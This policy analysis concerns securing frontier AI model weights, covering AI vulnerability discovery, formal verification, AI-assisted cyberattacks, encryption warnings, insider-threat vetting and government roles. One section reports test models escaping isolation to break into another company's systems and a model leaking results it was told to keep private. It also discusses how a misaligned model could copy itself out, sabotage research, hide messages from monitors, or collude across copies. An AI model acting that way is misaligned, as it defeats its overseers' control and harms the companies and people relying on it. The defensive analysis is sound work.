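In August 2025 DARPA finished a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. By DARPA's count, the finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote repairs for 11. The average task cost about $152, cheap enough for a company to recheck its software after every important change.

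Such tools could shrink the stock of zero-days that gives a top state much of its advantage. That stock is roughly the number of flaws the state finds in a year multiplied by the number of years each one lasts. A state that finds 50 a year, each lasting a year, has about 50 at any time. If defenders' AI cut the average life to a month, the state would have about four. But if the state used its own AI to find ten times as many flaws, it would have about 42.

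A laboratory can do better than this with software it writes itself, because it can search the code for vulnerabilities before anyone runs it, and outsiders may never see the code. AI therefore weakens one objection to in-house software, that too few specialists examine it.

A flaw in purchased software stays useful to attackers until the laboratory installs the patch, and an isolated network slows installation. Under the draft SL5 standard, an update has to pass through the staging area, and code for a weight enclave also has to be tested and signed. Meanwhile, attackers can use the published patch to locate the flaw. Isolation partly offsets the delay, because an attacker who knows about the flaw still has to reach the vulnerable software.

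Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use. The language C allows them, and the newer language Rust prevents most of them. Google reported in November 2025 that memory errors had fallen from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 per cent, as its engineers wrote more new code in safer languages.

Google's result is weak evidence of how well AI can translate old code. DARPA's TRACTOR programme is trying to automate translation from C to Rust, but a translated program can run without errors and still behave differently from the original. Even a perfect translation keeps the flaws that Rust doesn't prevent, such as a rule that lets the wrong person read a file.

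### What a proof covers, and what it leaves out

The best-known formally verified software is seL4, a small operating system kernel. A kernel decides which program may use which memory and devices. Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C do what the specification requires. If an attacker takes over one program, the kernel should keep them away from all the others. In a later DARPA project, hired attackers started with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer and could not break out of that part.

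The original proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, made no mistakes and that the processor worked as its manual describes. Researchers later extended the proof to the machine instructions on some processors, but they still had to trust the hardware. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let programs read memory the kernel was supposed to keep from them. The proof was still correct, but its assumption about the hardware was false on the affected chips, so seL4's developers had to add a protection for them.

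A proof also can't show that the specification is complete. The seL4 proofs about secrecy, for example, don't cover information that leaks through timing. And if an administrator gives a hostile program permission to read the weights, even a perfect kernel will allow it.

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or about 435 lines per person per year. At that rate, a large operating system such as Linux, which has about 40 million lines, would take more than 90,000 person-years. If AI cut the work a hundredfold, it would still take about 900 person-years. A tenfold cut would reduce the work for a component the size of seL4 to two person-years. An output-rate limiter, or the program that loads weights into an accelerator, could be smaller than seL4.

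AI has become good at small proofs. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs to meet thousands of specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded in 82 per cent of cases in Dafny, a language designed for automatic proof, 44 per cent in a version of Rust and 27 per cent in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. On an older test in Dafny, the best result rose from 68 to 96 per cent within a year. Most of these programs were much simpler than a kernel.

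A laboratory doesn't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small, well-tested program can check every step. This makes writing proofs one of the safest jobs to give to a model that may be hostile or compromised. People still have to read the specification, since a model that wrote both the specification and the proof could prove something true but useless.

### What AI already does for attackers

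The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. In May a later version of the model completed it in six of ten.

The increase is uncertain because there were so few attempts. If both versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. The more important result is that a model can finish a 32-step attack at all. To succeed in 60 per cent of attempts, it has to complete each step about 98 per cent of the time.

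The simulated network had no defenders watching for attacks and able to respond. If each step carried a 5 per cent risk of discovery, an attacker would get through all 32 steps unnoticed only 19 per cent of the time, and the success rate would fall from 60 to about 12 per cent. The simulation also had no air gap, output-rate limit or similar control, so it is better evidence about ordinary company networks than about SL5.

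The institute has also measured the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human. At the end of 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, and by May 2026 its estimate was under five months. Doubling every five months is more than a fivefold increase each year. If that continues, a laboratory planning in 2026 the defences it will use in 2029 has to prepare for attackers whose AI can handle far longer operations than any current test contains.

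Criminals and spies already use AI in real attacks. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) describes Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers misuse of its Claude models between December and August. Individual hackers ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Some completed a break-in within two or three hours and attacked dozens of victims at once. One group, including two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

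Anthropic also found that none of the intrusions used a new technique. The attackers mostly relied on stolen passwords and unpatched devices, weaknesses a company should have fixed well before reaching SL5. In one campaign, a group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to access an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt on its own systems failed, though outsiders can't confirm that.

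RAND's attacker classes depend partly on the number of skilled people, so AI can move a small group up a class without new recruits. A top state already has 1,000 specialists for an important operation, so its main gain may be the ability to run more such operations. If each operation independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, a state that runs five a year has a 23 per cent chance of at least one success, and running 50 raises that to 92 per cent. AI can't yet recruit an employee in person or plant a device in a building, so the number of operations that need people on site may grow more slowly.

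### The protected model as an inside threat

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which unreleased models had exceeded the limits it set. In one, models being tested left an isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. In the other, a model published test results that OpenAI had told it to keep private. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI disclosed the second case at least ten weeks after it happened. Anthropic's models had also reached real systems during tests.

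In these cases, two leading companies believed they had isolated their models when they hadn't. None of the environments was a weight enclave, so the cases don't show that a model could escape from one. But misconfiguring a test environment is a basic mistake, and a company that makes it will struggle to convince anyone that its far more complicated SL5 network has no forgotten connection.

A model can be a threat even if it has no goals of its own. A dishonest employee could use it to help steal its weights, or a state could plant instructions in the documents it reads. A model that pursues its own goals might try to copy itself to a server outside the company. It could also stay and quietly sabotage the research by changing a few numbers or hiding an inconvenient result.

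Some SL5 measures work as well against a model as against a person. An air gap blocks outgoing data, and a physical output-rate limit slows it, whoever or whatever is sending it. Other measures depend on the insider being human. The two-person rule works because it is hard to corrupt two people at once, but two copies of the same model may share the same hidden fault, so having one copy approve a program the other wrote may be no safer than having a single reviewer.

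Rinberg and colleagues propose comparing each public answer with what a trusted copy of the model would produce. But if the model itself hid a message in its wording, the trusted copy would probably do the same, and the answer would pass. The laboratory therefore has to keep the model from reading its own weights. Otherwise, the model could leak them in small pieces that look normal.

Defenders will want to use AI inside the network, because only AI can read all the code and logs that thousands of agents produce. A weaker model from another developer would be less likely to share the protected model's faults, but it might miss more problems. The draft SL5 standard has no measures specific to a misaligned model yet, so defending against one depends on methods that companies are still developing.

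### The encryption warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption methods in use. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, the NSA called these discoveries and existing concerns about quantum computers "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a second statement that day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director called the danger neither immediate nor widespread.

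Reuters could not reconcile the two statements, according to The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026). They are compatible if the danger is real but limited to a few very capable attackers. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggested as much the next day, when he called the discovery new and valid but said there was no immediate threat. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, adds that Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to use it and placed it in "the domain of national security". This should be much less reassuring to a laboratory that wants SL5 than to someone with a bank account, because the laboratory's main attackers are foreign intelligence agencies.

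Officials have not named the affected methods. According to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*, Cloudflare chief executive Matthew Prince, whose company received a briefing, advised people to treat anything that relies on RSA or elliptic curves as affected. These are the two most common kinds of public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an insecure connection or check each other's signatures.

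Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA, in its guidance, tells operators to remove several unapproved methods but does not say that anyone has broken them. The NSA also suggests larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. That advice would make little sense if the discovery had broken RSA at every key size, so the discovery may weaken only shorter keys or concern another method.

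The New York Times and the Financial Times reported that, before the public warning, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small, separate team in close contact with the agency. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this.

### What broken encryption would mean for an SL5 design

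Most systems use public-key cryptography only to agree on a key or to sign something. They encrypt the data itself with a symmetric cipher, usually AES, in which both sides use the same secret key. Nothing officials have published suggests a weakness in AES. Stern (2026) lists AES with 256-bit keys among the methods approved for US national security systems, along with two newer public-key methods, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The table shows what would happen to an SL5 design if a state could break RSA and elliptic curves but not AES.

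| Part of the design | What it relies on | What the attacker could do | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines between sites | A public-key method to agree on keys, then a symmetric cipher | Read past and present traffic | New key method, or keys that couriers deliver |
| Stored weights | A symmetric cipher | Nothing, unless a public-key method protects the key | New protection for the key |
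| Signed programs and attestation | Digital signatures | Sign a hostile program or impersonate a chip | New signature method, possibly new chips |
| Output-rate limit | No cryptography | Nothing | None needed |

An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries already do this. A laboratory that changes its encryption in 2028 can't protect what it sent in 2026. In the draft standard, weights travel between enclaves by courier, so recorded traffic would mostly reveal code, messages and research results. Using two encryptors from different suppliers doesn't help if both use the same kind of mathematics to agree on keys.

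A laboratory with only a few sites could avoid public-key methods on these lines by having a courier bring each site a disk of symmetric keys every few months, under the same rules that the draft sets for carrying weights. This would be practical for five buildings, though impossible for a public website with millions of visitors.

Stored weights are in less danger, as long as nobody has taken an encrypted copy to decrypt later. RAND's sealed module is meant to stop anyone from taking such a copy.

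Signatures could be the most expensive problem to fix. An attacker who could forge them might trick an enclave's accelerators into running a hostile program, though the program would still have to reach an isolated machine. Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that some equipment keeps its built-in protections for its whole working life. If the maker has fixed the signature method in the chip's circuits, the laboratory may have to replace every accelerator, and new chips take years to design and build.

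*What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) calls the news serious but manageable, because better algorithms already exist. The official timetables are slower than the SL5 Task Force's. The NCSC wants the highest-priority systems to change by the end of 2030, and a US executive order gives agencies until 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures in their most important systems. Cloudflare has brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027. A laboratory that wants the option of SL5 in 2028 or 2029 would need a date closer to Cloudflare's, and would have to ask its chip makers about signatures now.

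### Anthropic's own published result is a separate matter

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its unreleased Claude models had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of the underlying problems. Whitehouse, Prince and an unnamed US official said the NSA's warning was about something else.

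The published attack is faster than older ones only for keys far larger than anyone uses. At real sizes it is much slower, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky says the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. That number has about 300 digits, so no conceivable computer could carry out the attack.

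The result still matters for equipment that must last many years. Anthropic says it has less long-term confidence in the kind of lattice that both standards use, and the outside cryptographers who reviewed the attack expect others to improve it soon. A laboratory that moves from RSA to ML-KEM would therefore replace a method that may already have a secret weakness with one that AI has only begun to examine.

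NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the reviewers recommend two approaches: hybrids, which combine cryptographic methods from different branches of mathematics so that an attacker has to break both, and systems in which engineers can replace a method quickly. Both suit SL5 well, but quick replacement conflicts somewhat with sealed hardware, because an attacker could target whatever lets engineers replace a chip's security code.

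### Whether defenders can keep their lead

The old argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. This argument is strongest for a large network that runs a lot of purchased software. In an SL5 design, an attacker needs a flaw in every layer, and the defender can make some layers small enough to verify.

If a laboratory has eight independent layers of security and each fails half the time, 0.4 per cent of attacks get through. If AI raised each layer's failure rate to 70 per cent, 5.8 per cent would get through. If the laboratory then used AI to verify four of the layers and cut their failure rate to 20 per cent, only about 0.04 per cent would get through, a tenth of the original figure. AI would then have helped the defender overall, even though the other four layers had become weaker.

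This works only if the layers don't share a weakness, and the encryption warnings show how easily they can. The same signature method may protect the programs in an enclave, the updates to its firmware and the reports that identify its chips. An AI system that broke that method would weaken all three, even if engineers had carefully verified the code around them.

Defenders may also benefit because the companies with the best models can use them before anyone else does. They can search their own software for flaws and warn suppliers and governments, as they did with the encryption discoveries. If open-weight models stay about four months behind, as Epoch AI estimated, defenders have about that long before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. Four months is enough to repair most software but far too short to replace a chip. A state may also train a strong model in secret, in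 which case defenders could have no lead without knowing it.

The lead also depends on the security it is supposed to improve. A state that steals the best model gets the model's hacking ability the same day. It may not need the weights, because a new attack on encryption could fit into a few pages of text and would pass through an output-rate limit in seconds. CBS News describes the risk that someone could steal such discoveries from the laboratories. A company that protects its weights very well but gives its research notes only ordinary protection could still have its model's most dangerous discovery stolen.

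AI probably helps defenders more than attackers in the small, isolated parts of an SL5 system, where defenders control the code and can feasibly verify it. It probably helps attackers more everywhere else, including suppliers' networks and the office computers of laboratory staff. A company that reached SL5 would have to retest its defences whenever a much stronger model appeared, which could be several times a year at the pace of 2026.

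## Whether staff can be vetted well enough, and what only a government can supply

An isolated network still depends on the people who run it. A guard can let a stranger in, an engineer can weaken the device that limits outgoing data, and an employee who looks after the model weights can hand over a disk containing them. A foreign state can bribe such people, blackmail them, threaten their relatives or train an agent to apply for a job. RAND's experts gave OC5 attackers more than an 80 per cent chance of success with each form of human intelligence, but that estimate was for attacks on a company with only basic security.

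AI companies are unusually exposed to insider threats because they recruit from all over the world, and their researchers discuss unfinished work freely and often move to competitors. Even a company that buys better encryptors can't be certain what an employee will do under pressure in three years' time.

### What Linwei Ding took, and how Google found out

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company was of trade secrets, not model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and, according to the US Department of Justice, uploaded more than 1,000 files of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the secrets concerned the chips, networking equipment and software of the data centres where Google trains large models.

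Ding's alleged method needed no hacking skill. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that he copied text into Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google's software for stopping leaks did not react. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting his own company.

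The Wire China reports that on 29 December 2023, Google's security staff received a tip about Ding's activities in Beijing, checked his laptop's activity logs and found the uploads. The first upload had taken place 19 months earlier, but nobody had recognised the evidence in the logs as theft.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, but Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. He was sentenced to one day less than a year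 in prison. Even that exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, so the case is unlikely to deter anyone offered a top job by a foreign company.

Legally, then, this is a case of one employee stealing for his own business, which belongs in RAND's OC3 class. A trained agent would not pitch to investors in Beijing while still working at Google, so Google might never have received a tip about one.

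The draft SL5 standard would have made Ding's method much harder, because the SL5 Network has no connection to personal accounts and entering a Red Zone requires more than a badge. But these barriers are technical and physical. Vetting Ding when he was hired would probably have found nothing, since he started stealing three years later.

### The draft standard's five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues give every job in the company a sensitivity level (SenL) based on how close it comes to protected models and critical infrastructure. Each level adds obligations to those of the level below.

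| Level | Checks | Monitoring | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks, account audits | Secrecy agreement, monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form, deeper checks | Periodic criminal checks, account audits | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, deeper checks | Closer | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
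| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references | Closer still | Notice of travel, two-person approval |
| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | Interviews, with all checks repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire for US security clearances. A new role with a higher level or a warning from the monitoring system triggers another check. The company's insider-threat team includes security, legal and personnel staff and can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear.

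Such a team can notice behavior that computer logs don't record. NIST's catalogue, on which the draft builds, cites compelling evidence that conflicts with colleagues and continuing resentment often precede some kinds of insider crime. Watching for these signs helps against an angry employee, but much less against a planted agent, who has good reason to be pleasant and reliable.

Periodic checks also leave gaps. Ding's uploads lasted about eleven and a half months, so even at SenL-5 the whole theft could have happened between two screenings. The SenL-3 rules on second jobs and foreign contacts would have forbidden much of what he did, but they rely on staff to report themselves. Prosecutors said Ding did not tell Google about either of the Chinese companies he worked with.

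### What a private employer may not do, or cannot know

The form resembles the government's, but the company can check the answers only against sources that are lawfully open to private employers. An applicant who lies on the real SF-86 commits a federal crime, while one who lies to a company usually risks only dismissal. American law also forbids or restricts several measures that an SL5 laboratory might want:

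- The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests. Their accuracy is disputed, but intelligence agencies use them.
- Employers may not reject people for their national origin. In general, they also can't turn away recent permanent residents for lacking citizenship, unless a law or government contract requires it.
- California voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so the restrictions on departing custodians would have to take another form there.
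- Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. They also have not settled how to screen non-US citizens and staff at foreign offices to an equivalent standard.

A company may be limited more by what it can't find out than by what it isn't allowed to do. It has no access to intelligence files, so it can't tell whether an applicant's former employer is a front for a foreign intelligence service. If a recruiter approaches one of its employees, it doesn't know whether the same person has approached someone at a competitor, and it can't intercept the recruiter's messages.

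Companies can't simply apply for clearances either. According to a RAND report on federal vetting, a person must need classified information for official duties and have a government agency as sponsor. A researcher who works only on a company's secrets meets neither condition, however dangerous those secrets are. For its own jobs, the government has a broader category of vetting, which covers positions that could materially affect national security "with or without access to classified information", according to an official summary, the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. Extending this vetting to private laboratories would probably take a new law.

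US law already requires private nuclear plant operators to send the FBI the fingerprints of workers who enter sensitive areas without an escort, so that their criminal records can be checked. Regulators also require background and psychological assessments, but the workers don't need a security clearance. A similar law for staff with custody of model weights would give laboratories better information about those staff without making their research classified, though an FBI record check would still miss an agent with no criminal past.

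### How many people need access

Vetting can't identify every unreliable person, so a laboratory has good reason to limit how many people it must trust. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether access to the weights must be limited to the "low tens" of people. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were generally those that experts expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

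Simple arithmetic supports a strict limit on how many people have access. Suppose a state has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of corrupting any given person with access, independently of the others.

| People with access | Chance that at least one is corrupt after a year | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 0.04% |
| 300 | 26% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

The last column shows why two-person rules are valuable and why they work best in small groups. Both columns are probably too optimistic, because a state would pick people with debts or with family within its reach, and a corrupted employee could suggest the next target. If the chance per person were 1 per cent, even a group of 30 would have a 26 per cent chance of including at least one corrupt member.

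Thiergart and colleagues suggest strengthening the two-person rule with cryptography. In a split-knowledge scheme, no custodian holds a complete key. A laboratory might divide a key among five people so that any three can use it together. A thief would then have to corrupt three of them, and the laboratory could lose two custodians without losing access to the weights.

The draft's rule that two authorised people must always be present in a Red Zone could push the number of SenL-5 staff above the low tens. If both people have to be SenL-5 and work 40 hours a week, one site that operates around the clock needs at least nine of them, before allowing for holidays and illness. Five sites would need about 45, not counting researchers who need SenL-5 to work there without an escort.

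Narrow interfaces, which let people use a model but not read its weights, could resolve much of this conflict. A researcher could enter the building and run approved experiments without being able to copy the model. The laboratory could then limit the power to move or decrypt weights to a group as small as the stricter experts want. It would have to grant that power separately from the right to enter a room, because SenL-5 in the draft covers both.

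The laboratory would also have to trust people outside the small group of custodians not to compromise the weights. The engineers who build the interface, sign its code and install the output limiter never need to read the weights, but any of them could leave a hidden weakness. Reviews by several people and formal verification can reduce that risk.

### What a government could add

Rosen, the former White House official, wants the government to give laboratories classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. This help could fill several of the gaps that private vetting leaves.

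| Government contribution | What it would give a laboratory | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Classified threat information | Warnings about particular recruiters, front companies and suppliers | The recipients need clearances |
| Federal vetting | Checks against police and intelligence records | Delays, and the exclusion of many foreign staff |
| Counter-intelligence | Investigators who can follow, question and arrest a foreign agent | Agencies may let an operation continue to learn more |
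| Protected sites | Guards with legal powers, and buildings designed against espionage | Cost and construction time |
| Tests by state hackers | Attacks close to what a top state would attempt | Agencies guard their best methods |
| Legal duties | The same minimum level of security for all domestic competitors | Rules can become outdated quickly |

Threat information is probably the quickest of these to provide, because the government would have to clear only a few members of each security team. They could then act on a warning without telling researchers where it came from. Clearing the researchers would take far longer and affect many more people.

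Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, puts more weight on requirements. Gupta quotes her saying that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Requirements would remove some of the competitive disadvantage of good security, but they can't give companies knowledge they lack. A law ordering every laboratory to stop OC5 operations immediately would leave them as vulnerable to foreign agents as before. Rosen's and Neuberger's proposals therefore work best together.

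Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, goes further than either. He thinks laboratories working towards human-level AI resemble private nuclear facilities more than ordinary companies, and that transparency rules can't protect them from spies. He proposes to leave low-risk models unregulated. For intermediate ones, he proposes mandatory safety evaluations and state-enforced secrecy about their weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models, he wants federal vetting and clearances for staff, government-audited data centres, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

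Arnold's plan has the advantage of limiting the heaviest burdens to the few models that justify them. Its weakness is that it would base the thresholds on abilities such as autonomous decision-making and strategic planning, which are hard to measure. A laboratory may discover that a model has these abilities only after hundreds of uncleared people have worked on it.

### What Washington has done

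In an October 2024 memorandum, President Biden ranked threats to the American AI sector as a top-tier intelligence priority and told officials to help developers with security, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mainly aims to remove obstacles to innovation. Arnold criticises it as an embrace of minimal oversight, which fairly describes its approach to regulation. But the plan also directs defence, homeland-security and intelligence agencies to work with leading developers against hackers and insider threats, and it calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

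Congress has acted mainly through the Pentagon's purchasing power. The defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the department to develop cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys, covering insider threats, supply chains and theft, which gives companies that want military contracts a reason to comply. Arnold also mentions a bipartisan bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the NSA write a security guide for advanced AI. ClearanceJobs, a website for people with security clearances, sketches a hypothetical government programme along these lines, which might include continuous vetting and guarding weights like weapons designs.

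On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees (Associated Press, September 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An outside auditor could still be useful for SL5 if the audits covered weight security and the auditor's staff had experience with state attacks.

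None of these steps requires a company to reach a particular RAND level or gives ordinary laboratory researchers a way to get a clearance. The government has been more willing to punish thefts than to prevent them. In October 2026, almost three years after Google found the uploads, it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Arnold had already criticised Ding's indictment as part of a strategy of catching spies after they are inside.

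### Objections to a larger government role

Clearances don't guarantee loyalty. Edward Snowden and the CIA employee who stole the agency's hacking tools both had them. Vetting also produces files that are dangerous if stolen. According to The Cipher Brief, a breach that the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed in 2015 exposed the clearance records of more than 20 million people. Such records show who has debts or foreign relatives, so a thief could use them to choose whom to bribe. A laboratory that collects a Private SF-86 from every employee would create a smaller target of the same kind, and it should protect those forms almost as carefully as the weights.

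Because clearances normally require US citizenship, strict nationality rules could exclude many of the laboratories' best researchers. Some of them would then take their knowledge to foreign competitors. Just Security argues that laboratories can keep hiring foreign talent if they use technology control plans, which defence and other firms already have. These plans set out which foreign employees may see which controlled technology, and vetting is a key part of them.

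This is a sensible compromise, but a plan that restricted only foreign nationals in the legal sense would not have limited Ding's access. He became a permanent resident in 2021, the year before his thefts began, and US export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens. Limits based on what a job requires are therefore more reliable than limits based on legal status.

Secrecy can also make AI less safe. Outside researchers have found many of the known weaknesses in AI models and security hardware, but they would be unable to examine classified methods. An employee who warned the public about a dangerous model might face prosecution under espionage law instead of a lawsuit over a secrecy agreement. Arnold's argument for classifying high-risk models is more persuasive because he has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy. But he would classify the methods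 for building these models as well as their weights. SL5, as RAND defines it, requires only the weights to stay secret, so a government could protect those and leave most safety research open.

The hardest objection to answer is that a government that decides who may work on the most capable models can remove people it dislikes. American courts rarely review the reasons for denying a clearance, and presidents have used such decisions against rivals. Biden ended Trump's intelligence briefings in 2021, and Trump revoked Biden's clearance in 2025. If the state also owned the buildings and guarded the weights, a few officials could gain control of a very powerful technology with little outside oversight. Congress could reduce this danger by letting rejected employees appeal to an independent body, and by keeping the agency that vets staff separate from any agency that wants to use the models.
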